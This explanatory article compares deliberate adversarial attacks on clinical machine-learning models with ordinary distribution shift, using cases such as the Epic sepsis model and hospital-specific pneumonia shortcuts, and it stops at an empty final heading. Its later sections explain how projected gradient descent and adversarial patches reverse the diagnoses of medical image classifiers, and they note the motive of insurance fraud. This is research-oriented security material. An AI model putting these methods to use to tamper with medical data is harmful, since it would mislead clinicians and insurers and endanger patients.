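# Adversarial attacks on clinical machine learning compared with ordinary distribution shift

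## Clinical prediction models and the two kinds of changed input

A clinical machine-learning model uses patterns in the data of earlier patients to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a disease is present or how likely it is to develop. A model that did well in testing can still fail on new patients. One reason is distribution shift, in which the data change in the ordinary course of care, for example because a hospital has bought a different scanner or a new disease has arrived. Another is an adversarial attack, in which someone alters the data on purpose to get a particular answer. In both cases, the model receives data unlike the data it was tested on. Whether the two problems are similar in other ways matters in practice, because a safeguard designed for new scanners may not protect against deliberate tampering.

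### What the models take in and return

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category. ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), for example, grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, from a photograph of the back of the eye. Clinics in India have used it on more than 600,000 patients, and Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked its grades on a random sample of 4,537.

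The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the record-system company Epic Systems, is a risk score based on the hospital's electronic record. It estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model scores each emergency or hospitalized patient from 0 to 100, recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the company's own count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025.

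An insurer's claims model takes a medical bill as input and may never affect a patient's care. In the 2019 MIT lecture *Robustness to dataset shift*, Sontag lists the fields of a medical claim, which include codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, the doctor's specialty, and the place and date of the service. The model's output informs whether the insurer pays the claim, how much it pays, or whether it queries the claim. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) described how some doctors and hospitals pick the codes that pay most, a practice known as upcoding, and how insurers spend millions of dollars on staff and software to find unjustified codes.

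A language model takes in text and returns text. It may summarize a doctor's notes, list possible diagnoses based on them, or answer a patient's question. Often its output has no single number to compare with the truth, so the usual performance measures suit language models less well than they suit classifiers and risk scores.

### Training, testing and what the scores mean

Developers usually build classifiers and risk scores by supervised learning. They collect patients whose outcomes they know, write $X$ for a patient's measurements and $Y$ for the outcome (the label), and search for a function $f$ whose output $f(X)$ comes as close as possible to $Y$. What they would like to minimise is the expected error over every patient the model will ever meet. Nobody can compute that. As Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) explain in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*,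 developers minimise the average error over the $n$ patients they have:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $L$ is a loss function, which measures how far a prediction lies from the truth; the squared difference is a common choice.

A flexible model can fit its training patients so closely that it learns patterns that arose by chance along with those of the disease. Developers therefore hold some patients back and measure the error only on those. They usually split one dataset at random, so the test patients come from the same population as the training patients. A good held-out score is evidence about how the model will perform on other patients from that population. Expecting the same performance on next year's patients, or another hospital's, requires assuming that they resemble the test patients.

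Sensitivity and specificity, two common scores, depend on the threshold above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. For severe retinopathy or worse, ARDA reached 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the right threshold depends on how each kind of mistake affects patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting that up to nine women with benign tumours will have advanced surgery for each woman with cancer who has it.

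A model with high sensitivity and specificity can still produce mostly false alarms. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening a community for type 1 diabetes, which about 0.55% of people have, with a model that has 95% sensitivity and specificity. Out of 100,000 people, about 550 have the disease, and the model flags about 520 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,450, or nearly 5,000 people, so fewer than one in ten of the people flagged has the disease.

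The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a value near 0 means that the model ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. Because the AUROC depends only on ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change it, though doctors who followed the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

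Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, covers that gap. If a model assigns a group of patients a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 of them should turn out to have the disease. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients. The AUROCs were practically equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

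These numbers vary with the data a model is tested on. IDx-DR, another retinal program, had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a large prospective trial, but *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports 95.9% and 68.5%. Researchers therefore want external validation, a test on data from a place or time that supplied none of the training data. For the first Epic sepsis model, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* gives a pooled external AUROC of 0.65, whereas the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The second version does better, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37, even though both had tuned the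 model on their own patients. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more alarms with Michigan's.

External validation is also a partial check. Dockès and colleagues note that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit everywhere, independently collected datasets will all have the same distortion.

### Distribution shift

Probability notation makes precise what it means for future patients to "resemble" the test patients. Write $P(X,Y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, that is, how often each combination of measurements and outcome occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between $P(X,Y)$ in the data behind the model and $P(X,Y)$ where clinicians use it, arising without any intent to mislead. Many papers call it dataset shift or domain shift. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

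$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

A risk model estimates $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of disease given the measurements. $P(Y)$ is the frequency of the disease, and $P(X \mid Y)$ describes how the disease appears in the data. Each of the three standard forms of shift corresponds to a change in a different factor.

In the first kind, called covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. The correct answer for any given set of measurements is the same, but the model may have been trained on too few older patients to learn it. Dockès and colleagues tested this with UK Biobank, a large British health study, training models on 90,000 participants to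 predict who smoked and evaluating them on 9,000 others. Models did worse on old participants after training on young ones, but a flexible model held up better than a linear one.

Label shift, or prior probability shift, occurs when the frequency of a disease changes but its appearance does not, so $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, a disease may be far more common among patients at a university hospital than at a regional hospital, so a model developed at the university hospital will tend to overestimate risk at the regional one. Suppose 30% of the university hospital's patients have the disease, and a patient there with certain findings has a 50% risk. If 5% of the regional hospital's patients have the disease, the same findings mean a risk of about 11% by Bayes' rule. Anyone who knows the new frequency can use this rule to correct the model's probabilities without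 retraining.

The remaining form, concept shift, is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same measurements now imply a different risk. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that the COVID-19 pandemic had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Reweighting old records could not correct for this change, because they held no information about the new relation.

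Butler and colleagues think that most shifts in healthcare combine more than one kind of change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease and applied in Innsbruck, where 44% did. If only the frequency of disease had changed, the model would have underestimated risk in Innsbruck. It overestimated risk instead, so something else must also have changed.

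A new camera also fits poorly into the threefold scheme. The same diseased eye yields a different picture, so $P(X \mid Y)$ changes while $P(Y)$ does not. Butler and colleagues treat this as a fourth type, and Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, also count four categories of shift in medical imaging. For example, in *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, field workers in India went house to house with a handheld camera, using an algorithm developed on photographs from fixed hospital cameras. Its sensitivity for eyes that needed referral was 63%. The patients and photographers also changed, so the figure does not isolate the camera's effect.

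Language models have their own kinds of distribution shift. Butler and colleagues mention that some models trained on Western medical data perform poorly on local dialects and culturally specific descriptions of symptoms in poorer countries.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered in order to change a model's output. In the most-studied case the attacker starts from a real image $x$ and searches for an altered image $x'$ that the model gets wrong, within a limit on the size of the alteration. That limit is the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. Usually it caps the change to any single pixel:

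$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

If the allowed change is small enough, a person sees no difference between the original and altered images. Other adversarial inputs are visible. Finlayson and colleagues also attacked their models by adding a patch to the image. They suggested that upcoding is arguably an adversarial attack on reimbursement algorithms, since it often involves finding subtle combinations of codes that raise the payment.

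In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which pixel changes increase its error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks those parameters and commonly builds the attack on a substitute model instead. This relies on transfer, which means that an attack built on one model also succeeds against another. For their black-box tests, Finlayson and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as the target. They argued that a real attacker could often guess the architecture because most successful medical image models of the time started from one of a few public networks.

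In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models in Clinical Radiology Practice* contrasts this with evasion attacks, which change the inputs to a finished model. In the notation above, poisoning corrupts $f$ and evasion corrupts $x$.

### Where the comparison comes from

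The problem is older than medical AI. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their emails and break up incriminating ones with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can change a malicious email $x$ into $x'$ at a cost $W(x, x')$, which can include making the email less effective at selling the product, and does so only if fooling the filter is worth more than that cost. They also noted that existing methods for drifting data were unsuitable because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier, as spam mostly does.

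Dalvi and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows the classifier completely. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called that assumption unrealistic and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it, which is now called the black-box problem.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a faint, carefully computed pattern could make a neural network label a photograph of a dog an ostrich. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues used white-box attacks on medical classifiers for retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma, reducing their accuracy from around 90% to zero. They argued more broadly that American healthcare provided a financial motive for such attacks, because fraud was already widespread and insurers would probably come to require an algorithm's confirmation before paying. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and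 colleagues, 2019) presented that argument in the journal *Science*. A summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of the paper's authors worked, described health insurance as a very feasible place for such attacks to move from theory into practice, but added that they had yet to make a significant impact in the real world.

Samuel Finlayson and three of his five co-authors on the *Science* article soon turned to ordinary dataset shift. Their 2021 letter, with Finlayson and Adarsh Subbaswamy as joint first authors, sorts the causes of shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Sontag had already taught the two problems together in 2019, as two ways in which data at deployment can differ from training data. More recently, in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown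 and colleagues (2025) measured both in one experiment. They applied seven training methods to mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images, and tested the resulting classifiers against adversarial perturbations and natural variation.

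## How ordinary changes in clinical data make models fail

The 2021 letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* groups the causes of shift into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. These groups are more practical for people who run a hospital than the mathematical types of shift, because staff usually know when they have bought a new scanner or taken over a rural clinic, but they cannot directly observe a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2021, so the models in them are now old. In each case, a model relied on a pattern in its training data that did not hold where or when people used it.

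### Changes in technology

In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the software that held its intensive care records. The change had nothing to do with the patients, but the new system stored every measurement under a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, used the switch to test how well mortality models would have performed after such a change. Using 21,877 intensive care stays, they trained models to predict from the first 24 hours of data which patients would die in the unit. They tested the models on each year from 2003 onward, training them each time on all earlier years.

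The AUROC of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29 from its first test year. Three other kinds of model lost between 0.13 and 0.22. The models had learned which values of item 211, the old code for heart rate, signalled danger, but after the switch that item was empty for every new patient. Heart rates were now recorded under a code that appeared in no earlier patient's record, so the models had not learned how its values related to outcomes. Even with yearly retraining, most of the models did not recover quickly, probably because the old records still far outnumbered the new ones.

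Nestor and colleagues then grouped the 181 laboratory and vital-sign items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that items 211 and 220045 both counted as heart rate. The random forest's largest drop shrank to 0.06.

The usual way of testing would have hidden most of this. The public version of the database disguises the dates of care, so researchers had been splitting it at random, which puts records from both software systems into both the training and test sets. Tested that way, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.82. In the chronological tests it averaged 0.76, and the results varied widely from year to year.

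The same hospital changed codes again in 2015, when American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of codes for diagnoses and procedures. The number of codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro and colleagues (2025) used 239,246 admissions to train a separate mortality model on each year from 2008 to 2019, then tested every model on every year. The models did best when the training and test years fell on the same side of the switch. The researchers had first merged the old and new codes into broad shared chapters, but this was not enough to remove the effect of the switch. The share of patients who died was stable, so a change in the death rate does not explain the result. Each admission's year could be wrong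 by one, which may have made the break look sharper than it was, although the conclusions were the same when the researchers used three-year groups.

Image models can depend on equipment in a less obvious way. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a 2019 model that detected hip fractures on X-rays. From the image alone, the model had learned to detect the scanner's brand and model and the date of the order, all of which were associated with fractures. It did significantly worse when the researchers compared patients who matched on these variables. Replacing a hospital's scanners could therefore have made the model less accurate.

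Some equipment changes are harmless. The letter warns about new high-sensitivity tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A positive result on the older tests almost always meant a heart attack, whereas the newer tests can be positive for many other reasons, which could mislead a model. But *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) found no shift in the data for a mortality model resulting from a 2015 troponin test upgrade at two Toronto hospitals. The model used 91 inputs, which may be why changing one mattered little.

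### Changes in population and setting

Hospitals differ from each other in many ways at once. Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, built a model to predict outcomes for patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUROC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its training data, but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The study had only 820 patients, 116 of them in a test cohort, so the size of the gap is uncertain. It is also impossible to tell from the two figures which difference between the hospitals caused the gap. Finlayson and colleagues give a similar example from China, where a cataract-diagnosis system was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several hospitals.

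Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, went further and found out what their models had been using. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and then tested all three on patients who had supplied no training images. These are the AUROCs for pneumonia:

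| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an advantage only when the test combined their patients, where it scored 0.931, much higher than the other networks. On NIH patients alone it did no better than the NIH network, and on Mount Sinai patients alone it did about as well as the Mount Sinai network.

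In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In the combined test, most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most patients without it came from NIH. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient therefore usually ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule alone has an AUROC of 0.861.

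A network can use the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to do this correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, which varied between hospitals. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so removing the tokens would not have solved the problem. The researchers suspected that subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images made this possible.

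The hospital's identity was a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Training favors any pattern that lowers a model's error, and this one did so in the pooled data. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues built artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on the two hospitals together and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals together and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana figures overlap.

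In the main experiment, the network's AUROC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because the 0.931 had overstated its skill. The network read Indiana's images about as well as it read any others, since 0.815 is slightly higher than its AUROC at either of its home hospitals.

A model that a hospital trains on its own patients can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used differences between the scanners' images as a shortcut for predicting it. One department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images afterwards.

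Some shortcuts might pass external validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A model that relies on the tube could do well at many hospitals but miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not been treated yet.

### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

A model can also become less useful without relying on any shortcut. If a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 and 20% of patients have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients it flags 180 of the 200 with the disease and 80 of the 800 without it. Of the 260 patients flagged, 180 (69%) have the disease.

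Now suppose that the hospital starts to screen a wider group, of whom only 2% have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have it and the model flags 18. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of the 116 people flagged have the disease, or 16%. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and for a disease frequency $p$ it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

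Although the model and its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC have not changed, a doctor who has learned to trust its alerts would now be wrong to trust them five times out of six.

This happened in the pneumonia study. Zech and colleagues set the Mount Sinai network's threshold to catch 95% of pneumonias at each hospital. Of the patients it flagged, 48% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.4% did at NIH. The network's specificity was also lower at NIH (18%, compared with 43% at Mount Sinai), but this had little effect on the PPV. With a specificity of 43% at NIH, the formula still gives only about 2%. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

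Many conditions have a low prevalence among hospital patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model had a respectable AUROC of 0.86 and a specificity of 87.6%, but only 14.5% of its alerts were correct. If sepsis had occurred in 20% of the stays, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made more than half of the alerts correct.

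### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

The sudden arrival of a new disease is the most dramatic change of population in the letter. The letter's main example is the Epic sepsis model, which the University of Michigan paused in April 2020, three to four weeks after its hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, nurses had reported that alerts had risen to a level that felt untenable.

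In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' impression against data from four American health systems. They calculated how many patients the model would flag each day at Michigan's threshold of 6 out of 100. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, it flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after the first case, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

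This is good evidence that staff had more alerts to deal with, but much weaker evidence that the model had become less accurate, which the study did not measure. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were mostly healthier people who would not have set off an alert. If nothing else had changed, the share of patients flagged would have risen to about 14% because the total had fallen. The smaller total does not explain the some 410 additional alerts a day. Some of these may have been false alarms from patients whose COVID-19 looked like sepsis in the record. Others may have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of COVID-19 inpatients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even a correct alert could have been of little use because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis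 alert around bacterial infection.

Populations can also change slowly. Finlayson and colleagues cite an English study in which a model of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated over the years, most likely because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The model had learned how often people with certain measurements had heart attacks and strokes before statins were common. Once treatment had changed those rates, its risk estimates no longer matched patients' outcomes.

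### Changes in behaviour

Clinical data record what doctors do as well as what is wrong with patients. For example, dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a pen before cutting it out. Finlayson and colleagues describe a test of a commercial neural network for melanoma in which researchers photographed the same moles before and after marking them. The network's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marks. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* explains the direction of the error, reporting that several benign moles received a higher rating when there was ink next to them.

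A likely reason is that, in the training photographs, ink tended to appear next to moles that a dermatologist already found worrying. If so, the ink was an informative shortcut because it reflected an expert's opinion. It would stop being informative in a clinic that marks every mole, or where a family doctor marks moles for other reasons. The choice of test data can hide this problem. The study of close-up images kept its photographs with surgical marks but included only melanomas, so it could not show whether ink caused false alarms on benign moles.

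The decision to order a blood test carries information in much the same way. In research that Finlayson and colleagues cite, for up to 86% of the tests examined, the time when a doctor ordered the test was more useful for prediction than the result. A test ordered in the middle of the night suggests that somebody is worried. If the hospital then adds that test to the standard set for every new patient, a model may raise its estimate of risk for all of them.

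Subasri and colleagues measured the effect of a change like this on a model that predicted death within two weeks for patients on general medical wards, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered blood tests for BNP, which indicates strain on the heart, and D-dimer, which indicates clotting. The AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It also fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for patients with digestive disease after the D-dimer change. A hospital that tracked only the overall AUROC could easily have underestimated these large losses for specific groups.

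Definitions of illnesses also change. In 2013 the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses merged autism, Asperger syndrome and related conditions into a single disorder, so any model that used diagnostic codes or doctors' notes needed revision. Hospitals also use competing definitions of sepsis, and new payment rules have changed how often they record it. Patients change their behaviour as well, including how they phrase questions to a chatbot. After the actress Angelina Jolie spoke publicly about her inherited risk of breast cancer, many more women asked for genetic testing. News of this kind may prompt people with fewer symptoms, or none, to come forward, and the data from earlier patients used to build a model include few people like them.

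The last change on the letter's list is one that the model itself causes. Some studies found that radiologists became worse at spotting breast cancer when they used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, apparently because they relied on it too much, although early studies had suggested that the software helped.

### How common the losses are, and how large

Most image models lose some accuracy at a new hospital, and a minority lose a lot. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) cites a systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology. Of these, 81% were less accurate on external data than on their developers' own data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. Part of such a loss can reflect an inflated score on the developers' data, as the pneumonia study showed.

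Shortcuts are still a problem in recent work. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, trained a network to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia on chest X-rays. With ordinary training, its AUROC was 0.886 on images from its Spanish training sources and 0.827 on images from Germany and the United States, and the share of other pneumonias it recognised fell from 77% to 67%. The researchers had cropped the images to the chest to remove some of the obvious shortcuts. When they took the COVID-19 images from one country's hospitals and the pneumonia images from another's, so that the network could infer the diagnosis from the source, the gap in performance between familiar and outside sources became much larger. Their training set had only 509 images, so a network trained on a bigger and more varied collection might well do better.

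In Toronto, mortality models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals lost 0.05 of AUROC on patients aged 65 or over at academic hospitals. Subasri and colleagues think the difference may be related to location and the larger number of nursing-home residents in community hospitals.

Losses over time tend to be slower, unless there is an abrupt cause such as a change of software. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several long studies. One used 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland and found that models predicting in-hospital death stayed effective for more than a year, then gradually declined. Another followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years and found that they still ranked patients as well as before, but their calibration deteriorated.

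Some models held up well, even through the pandemic. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers trained them on earlier records and tested them on each later year up to 2021. Neither the AUROCs nor the estimated benefit of acting on the predictions changed significantly from one year to another. However, several of the authors work for Dedalus HealthCare, the company behind the models. The test was also fairly easy because it used everything in the record by the end of a patient's stay, when much of the evidence was already available.

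A big change in the data need not affect a model's answers. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) notes that a large shift in the inputs can be harmless or harmful, depending on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary, the line between the cases it flags and the cases it does not. For example, if a hospital admits many more patients who are clearly well, the inputs change a great deal but few decisions do, while a small shift among borderline patients can matter more.

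Even the German models were not entirely stable. At one of the two hospitals, the share of patients for whom the sepsis model raised an alert grew from 12% in 2018 to 17% in 2021, a trend that began before the pandemic. The model flagged about seven patients for every one who had sepsis in 2018, and about ten in 2021. Sepsis was no more common than before, and the AUROC barely changed. The researchers think the likely cause was staff entering more observations into each patient's record.

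## How small deliberate changes to an input reverse a diagnosis

The failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker deliberately searches for a small change to the input that makes the model wrong. Researchers with full access to a model have turned nearly all of its correct diagnoses into wrong ones using changes too faint to see. Without that access, their success varies widely.

### How the search works

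Training and attacking rely on the same calculation. During training, a developer holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss $L$. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts from an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and then repeats four steps:

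1. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss, which is low if the model is confidently right.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gives one number per pixel, showing how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, and make each pixel brighter or darker by a small fixed amount $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss.
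4. Project the result back inside the budget. Any pixel that is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original value returns to the limit.

One round of this is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the projection. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used 20 rounds, with a step one tenth the size of the budget. With a budget of 0.02, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and gets brighter every time would reach 0.520 after ten rounds, and the projection would hold it there for the other ten.

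The images Ma and colleagues attacked were 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers each. An attack changes each number only slightly, but it changes them all in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, so their effects add up, whereas those of random noise would mostly cancel. On skin photographs, the researchers let each number change by at most 1/255, which is one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. A single full-sized step cut the classifier's accuracy from 88% to 30%, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps, cut it to 0.4%. Repeating the step helps because the gradient is a reliable guide only close to the image for which the attacker computed it.

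To run PGD, an attacker needs a gradient, which in a black-box attack comes from the substitute model. The attacker also needs the image file itself, because the pattern that PGD finds fits one particular image.

An adversarial patch removes the second requirement. It is a small picture that the attacker pastes over part of an image, and the same patch works on images the attacker has never seen. To design one, the attacker looks for the patch $p$ that makes the desired answer $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible on average:

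$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ rotates and resizes the patch according to $t$, then pastes it onto image $x$ at location $l$. Because the average runs over many images, locations and angles, the resulting patch cannot depend on the details of any one of them. The pixels inside the patch can take any value, so the patch is plainly visible.

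### Three classifiers under attack

Finlayson and colleagues tried both methods in 2018 on classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma. Each classifier was a ResNet-50, a popular image network with 50 layers. Each had been through pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before the researchers trained it further on public medical images. For PGD they used 20 rounds and a budget of 0.02. These are the resulting accuracies:

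| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under white-box PGD, the classifiers were wrong about every image, with an average confidence of 100%. Their AUROC was zero, far worse than random guessing. Such a complete reversal is possible because the attack used each image's correct label and pushed the classifier toward the other one. Someone who wanted more patients to qualify for a procedure would push only toward the qualifying diagnosis, and would have no reason to alter images that already received it.

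The natural patch tested whether any patch would do this just by covering part of the image. The researchers took the images that the classifier rated most strongly as the desired class, shrank them and pasted them on in the same way. Accuracy fell much less than with the computed patch, but the AUROC fell close to chance, from 0.937 to 0.539 on chest X-rays and from 0.858 to 0.482 on skin images. Accuracy on the X-rays probably stayed high because few of them showed a collapsed lung, so a classifier could be right most of the time by calling everyone healthy. Covering part of an image with an ordinary picture can therefore make a classifier useless, although the computed patch did more damage and brought the AUROC to zero.

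### When the attacker has to guess

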